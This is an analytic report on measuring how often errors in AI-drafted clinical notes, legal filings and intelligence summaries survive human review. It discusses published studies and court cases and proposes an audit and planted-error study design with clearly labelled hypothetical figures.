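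A hospital that already has edit records could have a reviewer check random samples of untouched and edited notes instead of every note. At UC Davis, the doctors had concerns about 32% of the drafts they assessed. If the 143 untouched notes had errors at the same rate, about 46 went into patients' records with an uncorrected error, but the number could be close to zero if the doctors left those notes alone because they had read them and found nothing wrong. The pilot collected edit data and error ratings but didn't report how they were related, so it can't show which estimate is closer. Checking 50 of the untouched notes would have given a good indication.

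## Following errors into the final document, with evidence from law

If a hospital checked its untouched notes for errors, it would learn how many errors reached patients' records, but not what share of the model's errors got that far. That share is the survival rate:

survival rate = errors in the AI draft that are still in the final document ÷ errors in the AI draft

The NYU experiment found more confabulations in the edited AI summaries. Like most studies, though, it can't show what share of the drafts' errors survived editing, because nobody counted the errors in the drafts.

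### Tracing errors from draft to release

Professional documents often pass through several hands, so the organisation should save the text at four points: the AI draft, the author's revision, the version after a second person's review, and the version that readers receive. The auditor then works through them in this order:

1. Compare the AI draft with the sources and list its errors, including omissions. The auditor should do this before seeing the later versions, because knowing which passages people changed could influence what counts as an error.
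2. Look for each listed error in every later version, going by meaning rather than wording.
3. Compare the later versions with the sources to find errors that weren't in the draft, and record the stage at which each one appeared.

For the analyst's summary of ten reports, the result might look like this:

| | AI draft | Analyst's revision | After second review | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date (14 March in the reports) | 4 March | 14 March | 14 March | 14 March |
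| Distance (40 kilometres) | 40 miles | 40 miles | About 64 kilometres | About 64 kilometres |
| Transfer of parts ("possible") | "Confirmed" | "Probable" | "Possible" | "Possible" |
| Report disputing the transfer | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Ships (one) | One | Two | Two | Two |

Two of the draft's four errors survive in the final document, a survival rate of 50%. One is the wrong distance, which counts as surviving even though the second reviewer converted it into kilometres.

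The released summary has three errors, because the analyst also turned one ship into two. Dividing the three by the draft's four would give 75% and blame the model for the analyst's mistake. The auditor should keep the two kinds apart:

errors in the final document = errors in the draft × survival rate + uncorrected errors that people introduced

3 = 4 × 0.5 + 1

Unless introduced errors are counted separately from those already in the draft, a reviewer who corrected four errors and introduced four others would seem to have done nothing. It also makes sense to report introduced errors per document or per 1,000 words changed, because their number depends on how much people rewrite, and even a draft with no errors can acquire some.

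Release needs its own column because errors can get into the document after the last review. An editor may write the headline from an old draft and put "confirmed" back, or someone may publish the wrong version.

### When two people check the same text

If the author of a document misses 40% of the draft's errors and the second reviewer misses 50%, the survival rate is 20%, provided that their misses are independent:

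0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20

In practice, they will often miss the same errors. Suppose that a set of drafts contains 50 easy errors, such as wrong dates, and 50 hard ones, such as lost qualifiers. The author misses 10% of the easy errors and 70% of the hard ones, and the reviewer would miss 20% and 80%. Their overall miss rates are still 40% and 50%, but more errors get through:

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
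|---|---|---|---|
| In the drafts | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Left by the author | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Left by the reviewer | 1 | 28 | 29 |

The survival rate is 29% instead of 20%. It could range from zero, if the reviewer caught everything the author missed, to 40%, if the reviewer caught none of it. The reviewer in the table would catch half of a fresh set of errors but catches only 11 of the 40 the author leaves, because most of those are hard. An organisation that tests its authors and reviewers separately with planted errors and multiplies the two miss rates will therefore usually underestimate how many errors survive.

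Difficulty is only one reason why the author and the reviewer miss the same errors. Both may leave the report that disputes the transfer unopened, since nothing in the summary points to it. The reviewer may also assume that the author has checked the facts and read only for style. If both use the same language model to check the draft, it may falsely reassure them both. Asking the reviewer to start from the sources, or to check claims the author has marked as unchecked, should reduce the overlap in what they miss more than a second reading of the same text would.

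### Dictated notes, checked at every stage

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) is a good model for such an audit. The study used 217 notes dictated by 144 doctors in 2016 at health organisations in Boston and Colorado. Speech recognition software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers had the text from every stage and a recording to check it against. The error rates are a poor guide to those of current AI drafts, because the software is old and its mistakes were mostly misheard or missing words.

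A pharmacy or medical student made a new transcript of each recording, replaying it at different speeds and checking the patient's record where words were hard to hear. Annotators then compared all three versions of the note with this transcript. Two doctors decided which errors were clinically significant, meaning they could plausibly change how someone read the note and so affect the patient's care.

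| | Software's draft | After the transcriptionist | Signed by the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 138 | 32 | 17 |

The signed notes had 4.5% as many clinically significant errors as the drafts (21 ÷ 468). The transcriptionists reduced the number by 91%, and the doctors then halved what was left. *For the record* supports human review by citing a fall from 63.6% to 7.8% in the share of these notes with at least one clinically significant error (138 and 17 of 217). That fall covers both rounds of checking.

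This matters for AI scribes because a doctor who uses one usually has no transcriptionist. If doctors had received the software's drafts directly and still removed only half of the significant errors, about 240 would have remained instead of 21. They would probably have removed more than half, since the transcriptionists had already removed the easiest errors. But Zhou and colleagues warn that moving all the editing to doctors could increase errors if they don't have time to review their notes properly.

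The counts mix surviving errors with new ones. Transcriptionists introduced some errors, such as typing "hom" for "him", and doctors added information to 59 of the notes before signing. If, for example, 3 of the 21 significant errors in the signed notes were new, then 18 survived from the software's drafts, a survival rate of 3.8%. If the counts are complete, the survival rate was at most 4.5%.

But the counts were probably incomplete. When two annotators separately checked 33 note versions, only 171 of the 329 errors were found by both. Most of the errors that only one annotator found were minor changes to ordinary words, so the count of clinically significant errors is probably more reliable. Zhou and colleagues add that errors in edited notes were often harder to identify. If annotators missed a larger share of errors in the later versions, the true survival rate was higher than the measured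 one. The students also used the transcriptionist's version as a guide when making their own transcripts, so they may have copied some of its mistakes into the standard.

Some errors were more likely than others to reach the signed note. Medication errors fell from 186 to 6, or 3% of the original number, and diagnosis errors fell from 175 to 18, or 10%. Errors in physical examination results fell from 45 to 15 after the transcriptionist's edit and stayed at 15 after the doctor signed. The type of mistake also mattered. Nonsensical substitutions fell from 574 to 12, or 2%, while missing words fell from 2,829 to 133, or 5%. A missing word can be hard to spot because the sentence may still look fine, as it does with most errors in AI drafts.

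A doctor dictated oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed for pain. The software left out "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. The signed note therefore read as an instruction to give the drug every four hours regardless of pain.

The signed notes also contain direct evidence that some doctors hadn't read them carefully. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a blank marked with question marks for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen signed notes (7.4%) still had such a blank, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. These blanks were much easier to notice than a planted error would be. A few doctors may have seen the blank and been unable to remember what they had said, but they could have quickly deleted the question marks.

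A hospital or law firm would have to change this design substantially to use it for AI drafts. A dictated note should contain every word the doctor said, so any missing word is an error. An AI summary is meant to leave things out, so the auditor would also need an agreed list of essential content, like the one used for planting omissions.

### What law students submitted

Two randomised trials with law students have examined finished legal work. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026, first released in March 2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues gave students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan six realistic assignments, such as drafting a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint. The study compared work done without AI, with o1-preview, and with Vincent AI. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, meaning that it worked through a problem at length before answering. Vincent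 AI, a vLex product, retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them.

The 127 students each did two of the assignments under each condition, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. If everyone finished, that makes 254 submissions per condition. The researchers counted the hallucinations in them, and vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) quotes the results:

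| Condition | Hallucinations in submitted work | Per 100 submissions (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 1.6 |
| Vincent AI | 3 | 1.2 |
| o1-preview | 11 | 4.3 |

The company's headline says that its tool produced fewer hallucinations than humans, but the difference was only one hallucination. Even the gap between o1-preview and no AI could be due to chance. If those two conditions were equally prone to hallucinations, their 15 hallucinations would split at least as unevenly as 11 and 4 about 12% of the time. For the 11 and 3 split between o1-preview and the company's tool, the figure is about 6%. Both calculations assume that the hallucinations were independent, but a student who trusted one invented case may well have trusted another from the same answer.

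People also make mistakes with sources. Students who were not allowed to use AI still produced four hallucinations, though some may have broken the rules and used it. In an audit of ordinary legal work, some of the false statements in a finished brief would also be the lawyer's own.

These figures cover only the submitted work, so none of them is a survival rate. o1-preview might have produced 110 hallucinations, of which the students removed 99, or it might have produced 11, all of which they kept. The survival rate would be 10% in the first case and 100% in the second. Vincent AI's count may be lower because it made fewer errors or because its links to sources helped students catch more of them. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by saving the tools' answers and checking them too.

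Other results give some reason to worry about the second review. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that both tools improved quality in four of the six assignments, mainly through better clarity, organisation and professionalism, but that the evidence on accuracy was mixed. The exception was o1-preview, which improved accuracy in work about a single document that students had in front of them. A partner who reviews an associate's memo may take polished writing as a sign of careful work, and that sign becomes less reliable if AI improves polish more than accuracy. Both tools are now old, so the size of these effects may be quite different with current ones.

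### Revising a finished memo with AI

In the other trial, people wrote the draft and AI revised it. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz published it in April 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*. About 100 Minnesota law students worked on an unfamiliar topic, restrictions that stay attached to personal property when it changes hands. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, whose author commented on a draft of the paper, describes the four tasks:

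1. In up to 75 minutes, students read five sources and wrote a memo summarising the law. Half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half worked without AI.
2. Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
3. In up to 60 minutes, everyone applied the law to a client's case in a second memo, again without AI.
4. Everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

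The revision helped students whose memos were weak and often made strong memos slightly worse. Schwarcz and the other researchers had expected it to improve everyone's work. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz suggests that AI made the students' wording subtly less precise. The students were tired after almost three hours, had little time, and may have read their own intended meaning into the new text. Schwarcz calls this explanation speculation.

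AI revision could plausibly introduce errors in this way. If a student writes that a court "may" enforce a restriction and the AI changes this to "will", the sentence reads more smoothly but misstates the law. However, the reported result is a change in grades, which can fall because of repetition or vagueness as well as false statements. To count introduced errors, the researchers would have to compare each changed passage with the five sources.

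Regression to the mean is also a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. Grades always involve some luck, so the highest-graded memos will include some that graders marked too generously, and the lowest-graded will include some that they marked too harshly. If graders marked the same memos again without any revision, the highest grades would tend to fall and the lowest to rise. Every student revised with AI, so there was no group that revised alone to show how much of the change would have happened anyway.

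Schwarcz mentions that GPT-4 also helped weaker students and hurt stronger ones in an earlier trial, while o1-preview and Vincent AI helped both groups. Better models may therefore reduce the problem, although those trials tested AI help with whole assignments, not with a last revision under time pressure.

The trial's main result was that students who had used AI for the first memo wrote better first memos than the others, by 50% to 70% according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and also wrote better second memos, when nobody had AI. The researchers had predicted the opposite for the second memo. That advantage disappeared when they adjusted for the quality of the first memo, which suggests that a good summary of the law helped students understand it. A bad summary could likewise pass its errors on to everything a lawyer writes afterwards. The trial didn't test this, since nobody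 planted errors in Gemini's summaries.

The time limit affects how far the result applies to ordinary work. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) argued that 75 minutes was too short for the students without AI to absorb the sources. One of the researchers replied that the sources ran to fewer than 5,000 words, that the time had proved adequate in a pilot test, and that these students used an average of 69 minutes. The length of the sources supports the reply, but the average is weaker evidence, because people who run out of time also use nearly all of it. The students with AI were also told to check its summary against the sources and ask follow-up questions. Lawyers who skip those steps may not learn as much.

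### False citations in court

Trials like these use invented clients, but courts have recorded what happens when errors reach a real judge. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented, mostly false citations. It listed about 1,600 cases by mid-2026. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson) reports that a Princeton team combined its own search with other trackers and identified over 1,000 filings with hallucinated citations. The filings came from lawyers and people representing themselves. These totals shouldn't be added together, because they overlap and one counts decisions while the other counts filings.

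AI errors reach court filings even when lawyers have the means to check them. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known law firms in the United States, apologised in 2026 for AI errors in a court filing, although a firm of that size has commercial databases and colleagues who can read a filing before it goes out. Errors also appear in filings prepared with specialist legal tools. According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a federal appeals court in *U.S. v. Farris* found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal database Westlaw, in April 2026.

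Two federal judges have issued opinions containing AI errors. Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi withdrew their opinions in July 2025 after lawyers questioned the rulings. The judges' letters explaining what happened, which Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, make it possible to follow the errors from the AI tool to the court's public record.

| Stage | Judge Neals | Judge Wingate |
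|---|---|---|
| Case | A securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix | A challenge to a state law restricting diversity programmes in public education |
| Tool | ChatGPT | Perplexity, an AI search tool |
| User | A law school intern, without permission | A law clerk |
| Errors | False quotations and wrong outcomes for real cases | People who weren't parties to the case and words that weren't in the law |
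| Review before release | Not completed | Not completed |
| Who noticed | Lawyers | Lawyers for the state |

In both cases, the court issued a draft before the judge's staff had finished their usual checks. The errors therefore reveal little about how well those checks work. They do show why an audit should record whether each review took place. If reviewers miss 5% of errors but 2% of documents skip review altogether, about 7% of errors survive:

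0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069

More careful reviewing would not help with documents that are never reviewed. Wingate's letter describes a remedy for both problems. A second law clerk must review every draft, and staff attach printed copies of the cited cases. This makes a skipped review easier to notice and gives the reviewer the sources.

A false quotation can also do more damage in a judge's opinion than in a filing. If it appears in a brief, the judge may still catch it, and the other side has a reason to look for it. Once it is in a signed opinion, lawyers and other courts may cite it as the law.

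### Why court records give no survival rate

The court records contain errors that survived into filings and were later found. Calculating a survival rate also requires the number of errors in the original drafts, including those that lawyers removed before filing. Nobody has that number, because lawyers don't normally keep or publish their drafts, and nobody knows how many filings began with AI.

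The conclusion depends on how many AI drafts contained false citations, and that number is missing. Suppose that each of Charlotin's 1,600 cases involved one filing that began as such a draft. At least some false citations then survived in 10% of the drafts if there were 16,000 in all, but in only 0.1% if there were 1.6 million. Even with a correct count of the drafts, the percentage would be only a lower limit on the survival rate, because it leaves out filings whose false citations nobody noticed.

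Liu and colleagues supply part of what is missing. They gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's free version and checked the resulting citations, more than 8,000 of them, against legal databases. GPT-5.1, the model with the rate they highlight, hallucinated 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than some of its predecessors. The eight models averaged about ten citations per document. At that length, and if errors were independent, about half of GPT-5.1's drafts would contain at least one hallucinated citation:

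1 − (1 − 0.0657)^10 = 0.49

This estimates what lawyers and litigants start with when they use such a tool. It can't be combined with the court counts, because nobody knows how many filings started with similar drafts.

A rise in the counts is also hard to interpret, because people may be checking less carefully, more people may be using AI, or judges and opposing lawyers may be looking harder for false citations. Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document and choose less familiar ones. More errors could therefore reach the courts even if lawyers caught the same share of them as before.

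The mix of errors in the records is also misleading, because some errors are easier to find than others. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out within minutes that a cited case doesn't exist, or that the citation belongs to a different case. To notice a false quotation or a wrong page reference, someone has to open the opinion, and to notice a misread holding, they must also understand it. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on language models in legal practice, similarly argues that researchers can easily detect and measure only hallucinations about objectively verifiable facts. Even the AI checker that found every non-existent citation planted by the Princeton team missed 16% of the misrepresented holdings.

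If 1,000 invented cases and 1,000 misread ones reached the courts, and judges and opposing lawyers noticed 50% of the invented cases and 5% of the misread ones, the records would contain 500 invented cases and 50 misread ones. A reader would conclude that AI invents cases far more often than it misreads them. The gap would be wider still because misread cases are harder to attribute to AI. Lawyers misread and overstated cases long before they had AI, so a judge who notices a misread case may treat it as ordinary bad advocacy, and it never enters a database of AI errors. An invented case with a plausible name and number points much more clearly to a language model.

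A law firm could measure its own survival rate without any of these problems. It would save the AI drafts of a random sample of briefs and have someone check every citation in both the draft and the filed version. With ten citations per brief and GPT-5.1's error rate, the drafts of 200 briefs would contain about 130 hallucinated citations. If 20% of them survived, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, or somewhat more if errors cluster in the same briefs. Tools that make fewer errors would require a larger sample. The checker would have to read the cited opinions, because checking only whether the cases exist would miss the errors most likely to survive.

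### What surviving errors do to readers

The survival rate counts every error equally, but some errors matter more to readers than others. Researchers can measure this by giving readers different versions of a text and comparing their decisions. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either customers' reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for people who read the original reviews.

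The university and the published paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), both report that people were 32% more likely to buy after reading a summary. The difference was 32 percentage points (84% versus 52%), which means they were 62% more likely to buy (84 ÷ 52 = 1.62).

The effect is large partly because the researchers chose summaries that had drastically changed the tone of the review, for example from negative to positive. Such changes are rare. In an earlier version of the paper, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues' *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), a language model classified each review and its summary as positive, neutral or negative, and any mismatch counted as a change. Among 1,000 reviews of electronics, the four models in that version turned a negative review into a positive summary only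 1.4% to 2.2% of the time. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less inclined to buy. The experiment therefore shows how much a badly distorted summary can influence readers, not how much an average one does.

A summary can change the tone of its source without containing false statements. In one of the paper's examples, a customer calls a tablet fun, useful for the price, light and attractive, and sometimes "super fast", but is returning it because of too little storage. GPT-3.5's summary mentions the customisation and the choice of apps, then lists the problems with storage, connection and battery. Everything in the summary comes from the review, but most of the praise is missing. The classifier rated the review as neutral and the summary as negative.

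The experiment also compared short summaries with longer reviews, so some of the difference may be due to length. A better experiment would compare a distorted summary with a faithful one of the same length. The participants were choosing imaginary purchases, and no editor had reviewed the summaries, so the size of the effect may be different for professional documents.

The same method would work for errors that remain in an analyst's summary. An experimenter could give some officials the released version, with the dissenting report missing, and others a version that mentions it, then ask both groups whether they would order a search of the shipment. If 60% of the first group and 35% of the second said yes, the omission would have changed the decision of about one official in four. The same test with the wrong distance might show no difference. The organisation would then know to put its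 reviewers' time into finding missing reports, even if wrong distances remained in summaries more often.

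## Evidence from intelligence and other analytic work

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tracks whether a language model's errors reach a finished intelligence assessment. The closest studies measure how well analysts answer questions with AI, how much of an AI draft they keep, or how complete AI-written reports look, but none measures all three for the same documents.

### A German experiment with 50 news articles

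Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, tested 30 soldiers who were taking a German master's course in intelligence. The soldiers had half an hour to write a briefing for a military leader on the poison gas attack on Khan Shaykhun, a Syrian town where sarin killed at least 86 people in April 2017. Western governments said the Syrian air force had dropped the gas, while Syria, Russia and Iran said ordinary bombs had hit a rebel store of gas.

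All the soldiers worked from the same 50 news articles. About a third were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing, and the rest contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas" but were about something else. Fourteen soldiers had an AI tool that answered questions with references, shortened each article, and labelled the people, places, organisations and times in it. The other 15 (after one exclusion) had the same interface, but with a keyword search and the opening words of each paragraph.

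The soldiers spent 25 minutes answering 21 questions, each worth one to three points, and had to cite a source for every answer. They then had five minutes to rate how likely various statements were and how confident they felt. Seven experienced military analysts did the same tasks without AI or a time limit, and their answers served as the standard.

| What the experiment measured | Result |
|---|---|
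| Total score for answers | More than 6.5 points higher with AI |
| Short factual questions | Better with AI |
| Questions that needed an argument | No significant difference |
| Probability estimates | Closer to the experts' with AI |
| Confidence | No significant difference |

Both groups scored lower towards the end of the questions because they ran out of time. Part of the AI group's lead may therefore come from reaching more questions rather than answering them more accurately. Reporting the share of attempted answers that were right would have separated the two. Both groups had a half-hour limit, so the study did not measure how long the task takes with AI. Nitzl and colleagues nevertheless suggest that AI may save time, since the experts took an average of 3 hours and 49 minutes.

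Two trick questions in the experiment could have measured overreliance, although that wasn't their purpose. One asked which other nations had joined the American air strike that followed the attack, and the right answer was "none". The AI search answered both questions wrongly because it always finds some passage that might fit. The soldiers could have checked these answers against the articles, so counting how many soldiers repeated them would have given a detection rate for natural errors, though from only two questions. Nitzl and colleagues don't report that count.

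In the published results, the AI group outscored the other group on every question but one, so it must have done better on at least one of the trick questions. Some soldiers therefore got that question right despite the tool's wrong answer, though they may never have asked the tool. Going back to the written answers could settle this.

### How much of the draft people keep

Two experiments from 2023 measured how much of a model's text professionals kept. Both used models that are now long out of date.

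In one study, consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 for business tasks. The researchers measured "retainment", the similarity between GPT-4's text and the text a consultant submitted. One task was to recommend the brand with the most potential, using sales figures that were misleading without some details in the interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received a short introduction to using it. Graders who didn't know the right answer still rated the AI-assisted recommendations as more coherent, including the wrong ones. High retainment would be sensible on a task that GPT-4 did well, but on this one it could mean that a consultant had kept a wrong recommendation because it was well written.

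The other experiment gave half of its participants ChatGPT for tasks such as writing press releases and short reports. *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) first reported that 68% of the people with access submitted ChatGPT's output without editing it. A later version, with 453 participants instead of 444, put the share at 33%, with another 53% editing the output before they submitted it. Both figures are self-reported, and such a large change with nearly the same participants is a reason not to rely on either.

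The researchers also saved each participant's text every minute, which is better evidence. People who said they had edited were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text, and most for two minutes or less. Their editing didn't raise their grades. The tasks didn't require precise facts, so the experiment shows heavy reliance but can't show whether it was overreliance.

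*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) is a successor study from Google on work where accuracy matters more. Security analysts there write summaries of incidents such as phishing and malware for auditors and lawyers. In the study, they edited 75 drafts by Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024. The median draft changed by 27%, measured by edit distance, and about a quarter of the drafts changed by less than 1%. The analysts reported correcting at least a few factual errors in 59% of the drafts and none in 36%. Nobody counted the errors left in the edited summaries, so the barely changed drafts, like the untouched notes at UC Davis, may have been accurate or may have contained errors that were missed.

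The drafts probably contained errors. In an earlier part of the study, 15 analysts compared unedited AI summaries of 50 incidents with the original human-written summaries. Across 211 comparisons, the analysts said that the AI left out important details in 35% and made inaccurate statements in 42%. They mentioned inaccuracies in the human summaries in 4%.

These are shares of comparisons, not of summaries, because about four analysts assessed each incident. The analysts were explaining which summary they preferred, not listing every fault, so they may have left some faults out. In 41% of comparisons, they praised the AI summary for including relevant details, many of which the human summary lacked.

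The prompt may have caused some of the AI's omissions. Its instructions were to write two or three sentences and avoid technical words and dates, and some analysts then complained about missing technical details. A list of essential content for judging omissions should therefore match the model's instructions.

Two other analysts later preferred the edited AI summaries to the original human ones in 77% of 150 comparisons. But the originals came from real incidents in 2022 and 2023, when their writers may have been in a hurry. A fairer comparison would have used the 67 summaries that the study's participants wrote from scratch under the same conditions as the edited ones.

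One participant, an analyst, said that writing a summary made them step back and check that the investigation had answered all of its original questions. An analyst who starts with a finished draft may skip that check and miss omissions.

### Complete-looking reports

A draft can also seem to need little editing because it covers all the expected topics. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 121 situation reports by humanitarian organisations with 261 that two DeepSeek models wrote from tweets about the same five disasters. These reports tell relief teams what has happened, what people need and who is responding. Other language models scored each report on whether it covered 15 kinds of information, such as casualties and blocked roads.

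For Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019, the best set of AI reports scored 0.827 out of 1 and the human reports scored 0.821. (A second AI judge put the human reports slightly ahead.) But across the three main disasters, the AI reports contained only 5.4% to 11.0% of the figures in official reports from the same day. For every disaster, every judge also found that the AI reports included their date, issuing organisation and authority less often than the human reports did.

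Most of the figures the models missed were not in the tweets. A program matched 14% to 20% of the official figures to numbers in the tweets, but a manual check found that 21 of 25 sampled matches were coincidences. It also found that 5 of 50 figures marked as absent were in the tweets. Correcting for both errors suggests that the tweets contained about 11% of the official figures.

If an eleventh report disputes the shipment but nobody gave it to the model or the analyst, its absence from the summary is a failure of collection and shouldn't count as an omission in either one's error rate. Kumar's comparison can't show whether relief workers would have noticed what was missing from the AI reports, because nobody edited those reports.

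### Forecasts and decisions

Financial analysts' work is easier to check than intelligence analysis because companies eventually publish the earnings the analysts forecast. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) studied reports from before and after the data company FactSet added an AI tool to its platform in December 2023. Compared with other reports, those that cited FactSet drew on 26% more sources after the change. The forecasts in these reports became less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts, mainly where analysts had heavy workloads, for example because they covered complex portfolios or worked in small teams.

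A statistical model that made forecasts from the same kinds of information showed no such decline. Xue and colleagues conclude that the analysts had more material than they could properly process. That is plausible, but the researchers knew only which reports cited FactSet, and not whether their authors had used the AI tool. They also had no drafts, so they can't tell whether the analysts passed on the tool's errors or made worse judgements from accurate material.

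*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of AI for analysing public information and cyber threats, none of which tested whether AI help led to better decisions. More than 20 named hallucination as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system hallucinated. It found a rate of 4% under favourable conditions. The reviewers chose the studies partly by their own judgement, so they may have missed relevant work.

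One experiment in the review resembles a planted-error test. Ranade and colleagues had GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, write fake reports on cyber threats, and ten professional threat hunters judged whether fake and real reports were true. According to Palmieri and colleagues, the professionals accepted the fake reports about as often as the real ones, which would put their sensitivity (d′) near zero. But the sample was tiny, and spotting a wholly invented report is a different task from checking a summary against ten source reports.

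### A study of intelligence summaries

A study of intelligence summaries could measure what these experiments left out. It would also check the summaries against source reports, a step missing from Pfaff's proposed audit logs.

The errors to plant should be ones that matter to an intelligence agency. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets the standards for analysis. It requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also lists nine standards of tradecraft, including how to describe sources and express uncertainty. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of a US Air Force wing ask how anyone could verify that AI summaries comply. Four types of planted error would test part of this:

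| Planted error | In the reports | In the AI draft | What ICD 203 requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | The shipment left on 14 March | It left on 4 March | Accurate statements that readers can trace to a source |
| Wrong attribution | A port worker described the cargo | The transport ministry described it | A proper account of the sources' quality and credibility |
| Overstated certainty | A transfer is "possible" | The transfer is "confirmed" | A proper expression of uncertainty |
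| Missing dissent | One report disputes the transfer | Nothing | Use of all available sources and analysis of alternatives |

The directive also helps to score partial corrections. It defines both "probable" and "likely" as a 55% to 80% chance. An analyst who changes "confirmed" to "probable" has therefore added an estimate the report doesn't support, so the scoring rules should count the error as noticed but not corrected.

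Independence from political considerations is much harder to test with planted errors. A summary can slant a story using only true statements, and experts may disagree about whether it is slanted. Deleting a dissenting report tests for one form of slant, but a good result on the four errors wouldn't show that a draft complies with the whole directive.

The study would run as follows:

1. **Fix the sources.** The researchers write six sets of ten invented reports. Two experienced analysts separately list what each set supports and what a summary of it must contain, then settle their differences. The standard is what the reports support, which avoids treating experts' opinions as the truth.
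2. **Prepare the drafts.** The model in use summarises each set. The researchers correct its natural errors, after recording them, and plant the four errors. Each error appears in a random half of the copies, so some copies contain all four and some contain none.
3. **Assign the work.** Fifty analysts each write six summaries, one for each set. They start from an AI draft for four of them and from a blank page for the other two, in random order. They have the ten reports and the same amount of time in every case.
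4. **Save everything.** The researchers keep the draft, the final text and a log of which reports the analyst opened. Analysts also mark anything in the draft that they think is wrong or missing.
5. **Review and release.** A second analyst reviews every summary as they would at work, and the researchers save the version that would go to readers.
6. **Check the result.** Auditors who don't know which summaries began with AI look up the four tested points in every released summary. They also track every claim from draft to release in a random sample of the AI-assisted ones.

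This produces 200 summaries that started from an AI draft and 100 that didn't. Each error type appears in 100 drafts, which gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points, or slightly more because each analyst contributes several results. An hour per summary seems reasonable, because at the experts' pace in the German experiment, ten articles would have taken 46 minutes.

Finding the analysts would be the hardest part of the study. *SmartBook* (2023), a paper on a system that drafts situation reports, recruited ten military personnel with one to ten years of experience writing intelligence reports. An agency could more easily find 50 analysts and test them on the system they use. If only ten are available, the study could plant two types of error instead of four and accept less precise estimates.

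The invented reports should be about a place nobody on the team covers. Otherwise, analysts might correct an error from memory, or reject a true statement because it conflicts with what they know. Requiring a source for every claim, as in the German experiment, would reduce this problem. But it would also push analysts to open the reports, so the study should require sources only if the agency normally does.

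### Reading the results table

The study might produce the results below. The numbers are invented, and each column is out of 100. The first three results columns cover drafts that contained the error, and the fourth covers drafts in which the same passage was correct.

| Error | Noticed by the analyst | Corrected by the analyst | Still there at release | Introduced into a correct draft | Present at release without AI |
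|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | 80 | 78 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong attribution | 55 | 50 | 40 | 2 | 6 |
| Overstated certainty | 45 | 30 | 60 | 5 | 15 |
| Missing dissent | 35 | 33 | 58 | 1 | 12 |

The overall survival rate is 43% (173 of 400), but the individual rows are more useful because they suggest different remedies. Analysts caught most wrong dates, and the second reviewer removed some of the rest. The gap between 45 and 30 for overstated certainty means that a third of the analysts who noticed it didn't fix it properly. They may need clearer guidance on wording more than a reminder to be careful. Nearly everyone who noticed that the dissent was missing added it, so the agency should concentrate on helping analysts notice the omission.

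The last column keeps the agency from blaming AI for everything. Without a draft, 12 of 100 released summaries still left out the dissent. With a draft that omitted it, 58 did. But the real model won't omit the dissent every time, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The agency also has to know how often unaltered drafts leave it out, which it can learn from the natural errors recorded in step 2 and a larger audit of ordinary drafts. If the model omits the dissent in a share q of its drafts, then:

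share of released summaries without the dissent = q × 0.58 + (1 − q) × 0.01

If q is 10%, the result is about 7%, compared with 12% without AI. If q is 40%, the result is about 24%, twice the rate without AI. The results with and without AI are equal when q is about 19%. Drafts from a good model could therefore improve an agency's final product even if its analysts miss most of the model's omissions, because a good model makes the omission less often than people do.

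The calculation would differ for each type of error, and it assumes that analysts catch natural errors as often as planted ones. Leaving the natural errors in an extra set of drafts would partly test that assumption.

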